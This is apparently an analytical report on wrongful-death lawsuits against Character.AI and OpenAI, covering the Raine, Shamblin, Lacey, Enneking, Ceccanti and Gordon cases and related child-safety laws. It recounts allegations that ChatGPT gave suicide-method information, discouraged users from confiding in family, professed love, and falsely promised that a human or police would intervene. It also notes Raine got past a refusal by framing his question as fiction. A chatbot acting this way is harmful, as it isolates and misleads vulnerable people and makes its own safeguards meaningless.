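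Conway also had to decide whether the defendants owed Setzer a duty of care. Florida law usually requires people to prevent someone else's suicide only if they have custody or control of that person, as a hospital has of a patient. Garcia could not show such custody or control, and Conway relied instead on a broader rule that anyone who creates a foreseeable risk and can control it must take precautions.

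The claim that Google aided and abetted Character.AI required Google to have had actual knowledge of wrongdoing. Conway found that Garcia's allegations about Google's internal research into the dangers of LaMDA were enough to meet that requirement at that stage. Google told The Washington Post that it had never had a role in designing or managing Character.AI's model or technologies.

### The settlement

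Google and Character.AI agreed in January 2026 to settle lawsuits over various injuries to underage users, including two teenagers' suicides, according to Law360's page on the Peralta case, *Montoya et al v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*.

The settlement came before a jury could decide whether the app was defective, whether it contributed to either death, or what Google knew. It also kept an appeals court from ruling on whether a chatbot's output is speech. Other judges can cite Conway's order but do not have to follow it. Without a trial, the families' lawyers never presented the company's internal records in open court, so it remains unclear whether any system flagged either teenager's messages.

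### What Character.AI changed

Character.AI responded publicly to the lawsuits in general terms. It expressed sympathy for the families and told CBS News that it had "always prioritized safety for all users". NTD's *Colorado Parents Sue Google and AI Product After Teen Daughter's Suicide* reports that the company also pointed to its self-harm resources and features for minors.

Character.AI's age rating in Apple's App Store rose from 12+ to 17+ around July 2024, before Garcia sued. The day after she sued, the company announced a pop-up that directed people to a crisis line if they used phrases about suicide or self-harm. The app was then about two years old, and Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and Google had shown similar messages for years. A separate model for under-18s followed in December 2024, with filters on both the users' messages and the model's replies. The company also removed the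 Daenerys character that Setzer had used and several related ones.

Peralta wrote about suicide so directly that the pop-up would probably have appeared in her chats. Setzer's earlier messages might have triggered it too, but his last ones probably would not have. But a pop-up on the child's screen would not have alerted an adult.

Garcia's complaint cites press reports that Character.AI stopped building its own models after its August 2024 deal with Google and began adapting freely available ones, such as Meta's Llama. Tests of the app after this change therefore reveal little about the model that Setzer and Peralta used.

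### The end of open-ended chat for minors

On 29 October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would bar under-18s from open-ended chats with its characters by late November. Minors could still read old conversations and create videos and images. The Kentucky Attorney General argues that this was not a complete ban, alleging in the state's complaint that a newer feature, Stories, still let minors set up romantic and explicit scenes between characters.

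There is little public evidence of what the ban achieved. Assessing it properly would require data on how many minors lost access, how many returned by posing as adults, and how many moved to other chatbots. The company could estimate the first two, but the third would require a survey or data from other apps.

Experience from before the ban suggests that age limits stop some children. After the App Store rating rose to 17+, users who described themselves as under 17 left angry reviews because they could no longer open the app. But by September 2025, Apple listed Character.AI as suitable for adults only, while Google's store still rated it "Teen".

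Age checks are also limited because they apply to an account and not to whoever is typing. Setzer once got his mother's permission to use her computer for schoolwork, then created a new email address to open another Character.AI account. Karandeep Anand, the company's chief executive, said in November 2025 that he let his six-year-old daughter use the app through his account, under supervision.

Losing access to a chatbot may itself put teenagers at risk. Setzer died five days after his parents took his phone. A 14-year-old girl in New York, whose family sued on the same day as Peralta's, attempted suicide after her mother cut off her access to the app. These two cases are not enough to establish that losing the chatbot was the cause, especially since parents often take a phone away when a child is already in trouble. But they are a reason to study how teenagers fared after the company ended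 their chats in November 2025.

Ambrose (2026) argues that age verification and blanket bans are ineffective ideas borrowed from social media policy, and prefers transparency, targeted safeguards and better parental controls. Ambrose wrote the paper, *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank.

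Parental controls can help only if parents know what to look for. Montoya occasionally checked the apps on her daughter Juliana's phone and had devices charge in the hallway at night. When a police report mentioned Character.AI six months after Juliana's death, Montoya did not recognise the app and associated it with her daughter's interest in Disney characters and anime.

### Lawsuits since the settlement

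Government suits against Character.AI continued after the families settled. Kentucky sued the company on 8 January 2026, in what Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids' Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) described as the first chatbot harm case by a state. Kentucky accuses the company of preying on children and leading them to self-harm. An unredacted filing in October revealed further allegations, including that chatbots had encouraged extreme dieting. No court has ruled on whether these allegations are true.

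Pennsylvania sued Character.AI in May 2026 over characters that posed as licensed medical professionals, including one that allegedly said it was licensed to practise in the state. Setzer had also used a therapist character that was presented as licensed, though Conway noted that Garcia never specifically alleged that Setzer believed the licence was real. Pennsylvania's theory does not require proof that the character caused a death, because it concerns the false claim to be a doctor.

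Character.AI entered bankruptcy in October 2026. The company blamed its high costs and possible liabilities from lawsuits and dealings with regulators, and agreed to sell assets to Disney for $20 million. Forty attorneys general filed a notice in the case asking that any sale protect users' data.

### The GUARD Act

Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced the GUARD Act on 28 October 2025, the day before Character.AI announced its own restrictions. According to *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), from his office, the bill would ban AI companions for minors. It would require all chatbots to disclose that they are not human and have no professional credentials. Companies would face criminal penalties if their chatbots engaged in sexually explicit conduct with minors or solicited them to commit self-harm or violence.

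The bill's ban on companions would probably have covered both Daenerys and Hero. The criminal penalties for soliciting self-harm would be harder to apply, since Hero tried to discourage Peralta, and prosecutors in a case like Setzer's would have to argue that a role-play character's replies amounted to solicitation. Civil liberties groups and privacy advocates object that the bill's language is too broad, according to The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI*.

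The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on 30 April 2026. It went onto the Senate's calendar on 11 May, according to the *GUARD Act* page on wtfvote.us, but it has not become law.

Congress has also been considering other child-safety bills. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that a Senate committee advanced four proposals on addictive design and chatbots, setting up a clash with a package the House had already passed. Several senators had called the House package "toothless". On 17 November, *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* (Mollenkamp, 2026) reported that senators still hoped to pass online safety measures through the annual defence bill. It is unclear whether those would include the GUARD Act.

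New York's legislature passed a ban on companion chatbots for under-18s in June 2026, with fines of up to $25,000 per violation, according to Tech Times' *New York Bans AI Companion Chatbots for Kids* (2026).

The effect of such laws will depend partly on which products they cover. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) found that technology companies were trying to shape state rules to exempt some of their key products. A law limited to companion apps could leave out general assistants, which teenagers can also confide in.

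## ChatGPT and the death of Adam Raine

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in southern California, began using ChatGPT regularly for schoolwork in September 2024. He never picked a companion character. He died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, searched his devices after his death and found what he had been telling ChatGPT.

They sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 26 August 2025 and filed a longer complaint that autumn. The *First Amended Complaint*, written by the family's law firm, Edelson PC, makes the same seven legal claims as the original *Complaint* (2025) and adds an allegation that OpenAI deliberately weakened its rules on self-harm. Most of the public detail about the case comes from the amended complaint, which quotes excerpts that the family's lawyers chose. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI calls the original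 complaint's excerpts selective but does not say they are false.

### From homework to crisis

In the first weeks, Raine asked about geometry, chemistry, Spanish verbs and the Hundred Years' War. He wanted to know which degrees could lead to medical school, and in October he used ChatGPT to learn the driving rules for teenagers. Late that autumn he wrote that he felt lonely and bored, and that he had felt nothing when his dog and his grandmother died. ChatGPT explained emotional numbness and offered to talk more. When he said that life was meaningless, it named some philosophies that resembled his view and asked what still mattered to him. He answered that he lived for his family.

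In December he told ChatGPT that he found the possibility of suicide calming. It replied that many anxious people take comfort in imagining an "escape hatch". His parents allege that it began discussing methods with him in January. By his own account in the chats, he attempted suicide three times in late March, and he harmed himself again on 4 April.

The amended complaint gives enough figures for a rough timeline:

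| Period | Main topics | Daily use | Messages flagged for self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| September–October 2024 | Schoolwork, universities, careers, driving rules | Not given | Not given |
| November 2024 | Hobbies; loneliness, grief and the meaning of life | Not given | Not given |
| December 2024 | Anxiety; suicide as a comforting thought | Under an hour | 2–3 a week |
| January 2025 | First discussion of methods | A few dozen messages | Not given |
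| February 2025 | No dated conversations | Not given | Not given |
| March 2025 | Suicide attempts, his family, whether to tell anyone | 3.7 hours on average | Not given |
| 1–11 April 2025 | Further self-harm and plans for his death | More than 300 messages | More than 20 a week |

According to *Chatbots under lens*, The Washington Post later analysed account data from the family's lawyers and put Raine's use of ChatGPT at one hour a day in January and five in March. The complaint also mentions a peak of more than 650 messages a day. That figure seems to include ChatGPT's replies, while the figure of 300 seems to count only Raine's messages, so the two are roughly compatible.

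The share of Raine's messages that were risky is harder to trace than their number. Edelson PC says that messages with self-harm language increased tenfold, but his total messages also grew about tenfold between January and April. On those figures, the share may have barely changed, even though he was plainly in much greater danger. According to the complaint, 67% of his conversations included mental health themes, but it gives no monthly breakdown.

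It also reports that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, about six times as often as Raine did. These figures can mislead because a reply urging someone to call a suicide hotline counts as a mention, and because ChatGPT wrote at much greater length than Raine did. One of its replies in March was 384 words long, according to Tuquero (2025), a PolitiFact reporter who saw parts of the transcripts.

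### How an assistant became a confidant

ChatGPT sent that reply after Raine called it his only friend, with the possible exception of his brother. It wrote that his brother had met only "the version of you you let him see", while ChatGPT had seen everything and was "still your friend". In December it had sounded more like a counselling leaflet. No filing records Raine giving it a name or a role, so the friend persona seems to have developed from GPT-4o's default manner, the conversations and whatever the product had saved about him.

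OpenAI had some warning that this could happen. Tuquero quotes a company report, based on data from before Raine's death, which said that users "might form social relationships with the AI" and need less human contact.

ChatGPT's memory was on by default, and Raine left it on. His parents allege that it recorded his age, his beliefs and tastes, and his description of ChatGPT as his "primary lifeline". They call the result a psychiatric profile that OpenAI's product used to keep him engaged. The saved entries are not public, and it is unclear which of them the model received for any given reply. Memory could also have protected him, because his age, 16, and his recent suicide attempt were good reasons to doubt an innocent explanation for a question about methods.

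The most damaging excerpts concern his family. After one of the March attempts, he told ChatGPT he had tried to get his mother to notice an injury, but she had said nothing. ChatGPT replied that this must feel like proof that his pain was invisible to "the one person who should be paying attention", and added that he was not invisible to it. Three days later, after he described a difficult talk with her about his mental health, ChatGPT called it "honestly wise" to avoid opening up to her for now. He then wrote that he wanted to leave something in his room so someone would find it and stop him. ChatGPT asked him not to, and suggested making their chat the first place where someone really saw him. It offered to help him work out who might be safe to tell, or to "keep it just here, just us".

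These replies matter more than ordinary flattery because Raine was, in effect, asking whether to tell the people best placed to intervene. If the excerpts are representative, ChatGPT advised against it at least twice in one day.

ChatGPT also often ended its replies with an offer. In the autumn it offered to explore Raine's feelings or help him remember the relatives and pets he had lost. Later it added lines such as "I'm here if you want to talk more" to answers about suicide, and the day before he died it offered to help him write a letter to his parents. His family says that OpenAI designed these offers to lengthen sessions. An assistant trained to be helpful could also learn to do this without anyone intending to lengthen sessions, and only OpenAI's training records could show which happened. Altman wrote in October 2025 that the company wanted ChatGPT to act like a friend only for users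 who asked for it, and "not because we are usage-maxxing".

Raine was more isolated than he looked. He had moved to online schooling and often stayed up late, but according to an account in the Oman Observer, he went to the gym with his older brother almost every night and his grades were improving. His mother is a social worker and therapist. His father thought of ChatGPT as a study aid and did not know how much his son used it, according to a report in the AI Incident Database.

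| Question | Raine |
|---|---|
| Who set the persona? | OpenAI, through ChatGPT's default manner; he chose no character |
| What did the product remember? | His age, beliefs and tastes, and that he called it his "primary lifeline" (alleged) |
| How long and how often did they talk? | About seven months by the family's account; nearly four hours a day by March (alleged) |
| Who else knew? | His mother knew of some distress, by his account; his parents did not know what he told ChatGPT |
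| What prolonged use? | Offers to keep talking, constant availability and memory (alleged) |
| Could a minor get in? | Yes; the terms required parental consent, but there was no effective age check (alleged) |
| What did monitoring do? | Flagged hundreds of messages but stopped no conversation (alleged) |
| What did the model say? | Suggested getting help, but also discussed methods and discouraged him from telling his mother (alleged) |

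### Did OpenAI loosen its rules?

The amended complaint's main addition is the claim that OpenAI relaxed its rules on self-harm twice before Raine died. The first rules were guidelines from 2022. In May 2024 OpenAI replaced them with the Model Spec, a public document on how it wants its models to behave, and revised it in February 2025. The complaint reproduces the key passages, so readers can compare the family's description with the rules themselves.

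The 2022 guidelines listed self-harm as inappropriate content, to be met with a refusal such as "I can't answer that". The family describes this as a ban on any discussion of suicide, but the guidelines covered only content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm. A teenager's statement that he felt suicidal probably would not count. Tuquero reports that OpenAI says it has trained its models since early 2023 to steer people who want to hurt themselves towards help, which the models could hardly do if they refused to discuss the subject at all.

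The first Model Spec came out five days before GPT-4o launched. It told ChatGPT to give people with mental health problems a space to feel heard, encourage them to seek support, and provide crisis resources where applicable. It also said the assistant "should not change or quit the conversation". The family has a strong point, because this instruction discouraged the model from ending a dangerous exchange.

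But the same document still prohibited encouraging or enabling self-harm. The complaint says in one passage that OpenAI abandoned the refusal rule, but in another that the Model Spec "commanded ChatGPT to refuse self-harm requests". The second passage alleges that the problem was a conflict between this rule and instructions to assume that users meant well and not ask them to clarify their intent.

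The February 2025 version strengthened the instruction to stay, from "should not" to "should never". The family says that it also moved self-harm from the list of disallowed content to a section on taking "extra care in risky situations". The complaint shows the February list, which does not mention self-harm, but not a May 2024 list that did. The February text also listed providing self-harm instructions as an example of how the assistant could cause harm by simply doing what a user asked. So OpenAI may have made self-harm a lower priority, but it did not permit ChatGPT to explain methods.

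The timing does not fit the February change well either. His parents say Raine's use soared after it, but his use was already rising and his condition already worsening. The "escape hatch" reply dates from December, and the alleged discussion of methods began in January. A new rule has no effect until OpenAI trains the model on it or changes the hidden instructions, and the filings do not show when OpenAI did so. The May 2024 change is a more plausible cause, but it came before Raine started using ChatGPT regularly, so his chats cannot show how the model would have behaved under the old rules.

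Several of the alleged replies broke the February rules as written. The rules told ChatGPT to encourage users to seek support and to avoid "normalizing harmful behavior", but it allegedly advised a suicidal boy not to confide in his mother. The instruction to stay could explain why the conversations continued, but not why ChatGPT gave him information about methods. That looks more like a failure of the model itself. Long conversations may have made it worse, which OpenAI has acknowledged can happen.

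OpenAI kept such conversations open because people who mention suicide find it jarring if the chatbot cuts them off, a member of its safety team told The New York Times, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Sued By Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*. The family wants the refusal rule back. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, a children's online safety group, told Tuquero that mentioning a hotline while carrying on with the conversation "doesn't interrupt harmful engagement". As a middle course, the chatbot could refuse to discuss methods and keep directing the person to someone who can help. Similarly, a group of clinicians recommended in September 2025 that ChatGPT immediately say it is not human and cannot provide the support the person needs, then refer them to someone they trust or a crisis line.

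The family also alleges that Altman moved GPT-4o's launch forward to beat a Google event by a day, and that this squeezed months of planned safety testing into a week. The complaint relies on press reports and former employees for this claim. Seven more lawsuits filed in November 2025 accuse OpenAI of releasing GPT-4o without enough attention to safety, according to *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*.

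### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI filed its answer on 25 November 2025, denying the allegations. Particle's *OpenAI Files Court Answer Denying ChatGPT Caused Teen's Suicide* lists its defences as lack of causation, comparative fault (others share the blame), misuse and Section 230. Section 230 may be harder to use here than in cases involving Character.AI, because no other user had written a character for the chatbot.

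OpenAI's best-known point is that ChatGPT directed Raine to crisis resources or trusted people more than 100 times. The family's filings confirm that it sometimes did. According to the amended complaint, when Raine said outright that he was going to kill himself, ChatGPT gently suggested that he reach out for help and then kept talking. His parents said that hotline messages appeared and that he got around them, The Independent reported.

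The total shows little about how the referrals worked in practice, because a tally would count a referral as a success and leave out any later reply that discouraged Raine from seeking support. On 27 March, after another suicide attempt, ChatGPT told him to get medical attention. A few hours later, it told him it was wise not to open up to his mother.

OpenAI says Raine had suicidal thoughts before he used ChatGPT, and the family's complaint supports this by quoting a message in which he said they began when he was about 11. OpenAI also says he told ChatGPT that he had found information about suicide elsewhere, including on another AI platform. These facts make it harder to argue that ChatGPT gave him the idea of suicide or was his only source of information about it, but no harder to argue that it made an existing danger worse.

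According to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025), OpenAI also said Raine told ChatGPT that in his last weeks he had repeatedly reached out to people, including some he trusted, and that they had ignored him. The message about his mother and the injury may describe one example, though she may not have seen the injury or understood what it was.

The terms-of-use defence is weaker. OpenAI's terms required parental consent for under-18s and prohibited using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm, or bypassing its safeguards. Raine bypassed the safeguards at least once. When ChatGPT responded to a question about methods with crisis resources, he said he was creating a character, and it then answered the question. But according to the complaint, ChatGPT had offered in the preceding exchange to help if he was asking for a piece of writing. His parents say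 he learned the workaround from this offer.

Misuse is usually a poor defence if the maker could have foreseen it. OpenAI had published instructions on how its model should talk to suicidal people, so it expected such conversations. If ChatGPT had saved Raine's age, as his parents allege, the company also had a record that he was a minor. J. Eli Wade-Scott, a lawyer for the family, told Tuquero it was disingenuous of OpenAI to shift liability.

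### What the full logs could settle

OpenAI gave the court the complete transcripts under seal, citing their sensitivity. In an update on 17 December 2025, OpenAI said that the family had chosen to keep only part of them sealed and that the court would decide what became public.

The logs could establish how often ChatGPT referred Raine to help. The Washington Post counted 74 warnings against suicide in its analysis of his account, according to The Free Press Journal's *Here's What A Teen Spoke To ChatGPT*. That is well below OpenAI's figure, but the two counts may cover different things. For example, a suggestion to talk to a friend could count as a referral to a trusted person but not as a warning about suicide. Where each referral appeared matters more than the total, and the logs would show how many came just before harmful information or in the same reply.

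They would also show whether the excerpts about his family were typical or were exceptions among many replies that encouraged him to confide in his relatives. The parties disagree about how long he used ChatGPT. OpenAI says roughly nine months, according to *OpenAI claims teen circumvented safety features before suicide that ChatGPT helped plan*, while the family says about seven. OpenAI may be including occasional use before September 2024.

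The family's lawyers also dispute OpenAI's explanation that safeguards weaken over many messages. They call it a distraction and say that ChatGPT sometimes gave Raine no warning even in a first exchange. Comparing ChatGPT's replies to his risky messages early and late in each conversation would test this. If the early replies were as bad as the late ones, length was not the main problem.

The transcripts can't show whether the people around Raine noticed his attempts to reach them, or whether he would have told his mother if ChatGPT had encouraged him to. Finding out why OpenAI changed its rules would take internal emails, test results and training records, which the family could seek in discovery.

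### Where the case stands

In January 2026 the Raines opposed a request to coordinate their suit with the other ChatGPT cases in California. First County Bank, which is suing over the death of Suzanne Adams, also opposed it, while OpenAI supported it. Judge Stephen Murphy of the San Francisco Superior Court granted the request on 3 February. His order does not record the Raines' reasons, but they had sued more than two months before the families who asked for coordination and may have feared losing their head start.

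The order paused their case until a coordination judge took over. In the meantime, no party could file discovery motions or challenge the legal basis of a complaint, although the two sides still had to try to resolve existing discovery disputes. OpenAI had already asked for a stay, and the order made a hearing on that request unnecessary.

The Raines' claims, including the one about OpenAI's rules, remain undecided. In *An update on our mental health-related work* (27 February 2026), OpenAI said the plaintiffs' lawyers had told the court they intended to file new cases, which the company expected to join the same proceeding.

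## Other deaths in the coordinated ChatGPT lawsuits

The Raines' suit is now part of Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding 5431 (JCCP 5431), titled *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. California uses this procedure when similar suits are pending in several counties. One judge oversees the exchange of evidence and the legal arguments before trial, but the suits remain separate and each can still have its own trial.

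On 14 November 2025, eight days after suing OpenAI, seven plaintiffs petitioned to have their suits coordinated with the Raines', for a total of eight. Four had lost a relative: Zane Shamblin, Amaurie Lacey, Joshua Enneking or Joe Ceccanti. The other three, Hannah Madden, Allan Brooks and Jacob Irwin, were suing over their own breakdowns. Four more suits were added before the hearing, including First County Bank's over the death of Suzanne Adams and one by Austin Gordon's mother, whose surname is Gray.

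San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026), by Judge Stephen Murphy, coordinated all twelve lawsuits over the objections of the Raines and the bank. Murphy left out a thirteenth because he had not seen proof that its lawyers had given proper notice. He also named a single appeals court to review rulings in the coordinated cases, which should spare the families conflicting decisions on questions such as whether ChatGPT is a product.

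On 16 October 2026, Tech Justice Law (2026), the advocacy group formerly called the Tech Justice Law Project, announced three more suits in San Francisco. By 1 December there were 33 coordinated suits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). In one of them, a Lebanese father claims that dark philosophical discussions with ChatGPT led his 15-year-old son to suicide. The coordinated proceeding apparently has no trial date yet.

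### What the petition claims

The petition attributes the harm in all eight original cases to the five features in the Raines' complaint: memory, a human-like manner, sycophancy, pressure to keep talking and constant availability. The list is the plaintiffs' own, and their lawyers had an interest in making the cases look alike because coordination depends on common questions of fact or law.

The petition's case summaries are just as uniform. They attribute all five deaths to "AI-related delusional disorder, suicidal ideation, and death", although the Shamblin complaint mainly describes depression and withdrawal. The petition also lists a wrongful death claim for Madden, who is alive, and gives Enneking's age as both 32 and 26. It dates the harm in every case to April 2025 or later, but Shamblin's parents allege that ChatGPT was already harming him in 2024. The individual complaints are a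 better guide to what happened to each person.

Four of the families, unlike the Raines, allege that OpenAI broke a California criminal law against deliberately aiding or encouraging a suicide. In a civil case, breaking a law meant to protect people can count as negligence in itself, a doctrine called negligence per se. The families will probably have difficulty proving that OpenAI acted deliberately, since the encouragement came from a program and they would have to connect it to the intentions of people at the company. Shamblin's parents also cite manslaughter as a basis for negligence, and Tech Justice Law's *Shamblin v. OpenAI, Inc.* describes them as the first plaintiffs to do so against OpenAI.

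### Zane Shamblin

Shamblin, a 23-year-old Texan, died on 25 July 2025, two months after finishing a master's degree in business. His case has the fullest public record of the five. His parents attached the transcript of his last conversation to their complaint. In a report carried by KTVZ, CNN said it had read nearly 70 pages of chats from his final hours and excerpts from thousands more, and found that ChatGPT repeatedly encouraged him as he discussed ending his life.

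He began using ChatGPT for coursework in October 2023. Social Media Victims Law Center's *Amended Complaint* (2026), filed for his parents, traces the change in ChatGPT's tone through dated messages. In November 2023 he asked how it was going, and ChatGPT answered that it was only a computer program and had no feelings. In January 2024 he mentioned struggling with overthinking, and it encouraged him, in relaxed lower-case sentences, to see a therapist. By December it was greeting him with "yo wassup melon man".

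Shamblin's parents blame changes that OpenAI made to ChatGPT to gain an advantage over competitors. But the casual style appeared in January 2024, four months before GPT-4o came out, and Shamblin wrote in the same slang himself, which the model would tend to match. His parents also allege that ChatGPT saved notes about him by default. These notes could have carried the style into new chats. The persona may therefore have come partly from OpenAI's training and partly from Shamblin's own messages.

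Some of his difficulties began before he used ChatGPT. In August 2023 he told his parents that he had once considered suicide in high school. In December 2024 he told a doctor he was having a hard time, and the doctor prescribed antidepressants. By July 2025, according to his own messages, he was using AI apps from 11 a.m. to 3 a.m. every day. His parents' lawyers refer to "AI products" in the plural here, so ChatGPT may account for only some of those hours.

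On 2 June 2025 he wrote that he had thought about suicide every day for about two months. That conversation lasted almost four hours, and ChatGPT mentioned a crisis line twice. Two days later he stopped answering his parents' calls. When he felt guilty about not texting his mother on her birthday, ChatGPT told him that he did not owe anyone his presence just because of a date on the calendar. His parents could see that his phone had not moved for days, and on 17 June they asked the police to check on him. ChatGPT called the visit "violating". Four days later he let a call from his father ring out, and ChatGPT called this a "power move".

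These replies resemble the ones that discouraged Adam Raine from confiding in his mother, but they continued for weeks and concerned a family that was trying to reach him. There were exceptions, such as on 4 July, when ChatGPT offered to help him write a short message to let his siblings know he was alive.

Later in the same conversation, ChatGPT told him that a trained human was taking over. When he asked whether it could really do that, it said it could not, and that the message appeared automatically when a conversation became serious. The lawyers treat the message as a broken safety feature. But it addressed him by name and was mostly in the lower-case style of the rest of the chat, so the model may have invented it, and possibly the explanation too. OpenAI should be able to tell from its records which program produced the message.

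His last conversation began shortly before midnight on 24 July and lasted about four and a half hours. He told ChatGPT that he planned to die that night. It told him five times that it loved him and mentioned the crisis line once. When he said that he would miss his younger brother's graduation, it played down the loss instead of treating it as a reason to live. It did not promise again that a human would join the chat until near the end, when it did so five times, but nobody joined.

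His parents argue that he had not made up his mind, because he spent hours talking and wrote about his plan in conditional terms. That reading is reasonable, though it doesn't prove that he would have accepted help. There was time to offer help, which is rarely so clear in the other cases.

### Amaurie Lacey and Joshua Enneking

Lacey, a 17-year-old high school student in Georgia, died on 2 June 2025. He first used ChatGPT for homework and later turned to it for support as his depression worsened, according to Social Media Victims Law Center's *ChatGPT Lawsuits for Suicide & Self Harm (2026)*. His father, Cedric Lacey, alleges that his son became dependent on it within weeks and withdrew from activities and relationships. In Tech Justice Law's *Lacey v. OpenAI, Inc.*, the family's lawyers say ChatGPT then gave him explicit information about a method of suicide.

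It is unclear whether the depression or the dependence came first. The law firm's summary suggests that he was already depressed when he turned to ChatGPT for support, but *He was 17 and asked ChatGPT for help* (Ortutay, 2025) quotes the complaint's allegation that ChatGPT caused the depression. Medical and school records might show which came first.

The allegation that ChatGPT gave him information about a method is easier to judge. If the log contains that information, ChatGPT should have refused under OpenAI's own rules, regardless of how long he had used it or what it remembered about him.

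Enneking, a 26-year-old in Florida, died in August 2025 after talking to ChatGPT for months about his anxiety and suicidal thoughts. His mother, Karen Enneking, alleges that ChatGPT agreed that suicide was the only way out and gave him information about a method. According to Tech Justice Law's *Enneking v. OpenAI, Inc.*, it had also told him that if he described detailed, imminent plans, the chat would go to the police. He spent hours describing his plans to ChatGPT on the day he died, but neither the police nor anyone else came.

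The lawyers interpret this as a cry for help. The log could support that interpretation, for example if he asked when somebody would arrive. He might instead have been confiding in ChatGPT, as he had done for months.

A model has no information about how its conversations are monitored unless the company supplies it, usually in the system prompt. If a user asks what will happen to an alarming message, the model can still answer confidently, and one plausible answer is that the police will be called. So the false promise probably came from the model, but OpenAI could have prevented the harm in the deployment, either by giving the model an accurate description of its monitoring or by building the escalation that ChatGPT described.

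The plaintiffs' lawyers have given inconsistent accounts of OpenAI's capacity for human review. In its account of the Enneking case, Tech Justice Law says that no human review system existed. When the suits were filed, the Tech Justice Law Project (2025) said that OpenAI was technically able to flag messages for human review but chose not to.

### Joe Ceccanti

Ceccanti, a 48-year-old in Oregon, was one of ChatGPT's earliest users and had no trouble with it at first. His widow, Kate Fox, alleges that he began having delusions after GPT-4o replaced the earlier model. According to Tech Justice Law's *Fox v. OpenAI, Inc.*, he came to believe that he had broken mathematics and physics, and the conversations turned to AI deities. Eventually his messages and ChatGPT's replies became a mixture of symbols, gibberish and poetry.

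Fox urged him to stop, and he tried. He then had what the lawyers describe as withdrawal symptoms and a break in which he could not recognise himself or his wife. He was involuntarily committed to hospital and struggled to recover after his release. After another crisis, a behavioural health centre took him in and released him within hours, and he died by suicide.

His wife knew he was using ChatGPT and wanted him to stop, and clinicians saw him in at least two crises. It is unclear from the lawyers' summary whether he went back to ChatGPT after leaving hospital. If he did, ChatGPT's replies from those weeks could show whether it revived his delusions. If he did not, the case depends on lasting effects from earlier conversations, and OpenAI could point to later events, including the centre's decision to release him.

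A safety system would also have had to detect different signs in his case, since the summary mentions no conversation about suicide. A classifier that checked only for signs of self-harm might have flagged nothing in months of messages about physics and gods, even as he became seriously ill.

Stopping use of the chatbot may itself have been dangerous, as it may have been for the teenagers who lost access to Character.AI. But a man who stops using a chatbot because he is becoming ill may get worse anyway. The lawyers' term "AI delusional disorder" is not an established psychiatric diagnosis, so it does not settle whether stopping did harm.

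### Austin Gordon

Gordon died in the autumn of 2025 at age 40. He was seeing a therapist and taking medication after a long relationship ended. His mother alleges that he became emotionally dependent on ChatGPT in late 2024. Courthouse News reported that he called it Juniper, that it called him Seeker, and that when he said he loved it, it said it loved him too. The two names gave him something close to the companions on Character.AI, although ChatGPT had no romantic character for him to choose.

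His mother alleges that in October 2025 ChatGPT turned his favourite childhood book, *Goodnight Moon*, into a comforting text about death. Her lawyers called it a "suicide lullaby", CBS News reported. They allege that ChatGPT described the end of existence as peaceful and beautiful, although he had told it that he did not want to die. Police found his body three days after that exchange ended.

A simple rule could prohibit the method information alleged in Lacey's and Enneking's cases. A reassuring passage about death is harder to prohibit because hospices and bereaved families use similar language. The passage was dangerous in Gordon's case because of what he had already told ChatGPT about his sadness and his mental health. As with Setzer's last messages, a safeguard would have had to take the earlier conversations into account.

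He died two months after the Raines sued. OpenAI had introduced parental controls in September 2025, but they could not have helped a 40-year-old. Having other people in his life did not prevent his death either. 404 Media's *Tell Everyone* tells the story through his former partner, Megan Jones. He left her a letter calling her the love of his life.

### The five cases compared

Most of these answers are allegations by the families. The account of Shamblin's last night also has support from CNN's reading of his chats.

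| Question | Shamblin | Lacey | Enneking | Ceccanti | Gordon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who set the persona? | Default manner, plus his own slang | Apparently the default | Apparently the default | Apparently the default | Default manner, plus pet names |
| What did the product remember? | Saved notes about him | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| How long and how often did they talk? | 21 months; last session over four hours | Weeks of dependence | Months; hours on the last day | An early user; hours unknown | About a year of dependence |
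| Who else knew? | Parents and a doctor knew of some distress | Unknown | Unknown | His wife knew of his use; clinicians saw him in crisis | He had a therapist |
| What prolonged use? | Promises always to be there | Encouragement to keep relying on it | Possibly the promise of police help | Follow-up questions and flattery | Affection on both sides |
| Could a minor get in? | Adult | Yes | Adult | Adult | Adult |
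| What did monitoring do? | Gave crisis lines; perhaps triggered false promises of a human | Did not interrupt | Sent nobody | Unknown | Unknown |
| What did the model say? | Supported withdrawal and suicide | Gave information about a method | Endorsed despair; gave information about a method | Fed grand delusions | Professed love; made death sound peaceful |

The memory row is mostly empty, even though memory is the first feature listed in the petition. Tech Justice Law's pages on Shamblin, Lacey, Enneking and Ceccanti all include the same sentence claiming that GPT-4o was designed to track past conversations. That claim is about the product, and only Shamblin's complaint gives much detail about what GPT-4o saved about a particular person.

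The listed features also explain some deaths better than others. Memory, warmth and constant availability could account for the attachments that Shamblin and Gordon formed over many months. They explain less well why ChatGPT gave Lacey information about a method, because a model with weak refusals might give the same answer to someone on their first day of use. For Enneking, a truthful answer about the police might have mattered more than a colder tone.

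### The plaintiffs who survived

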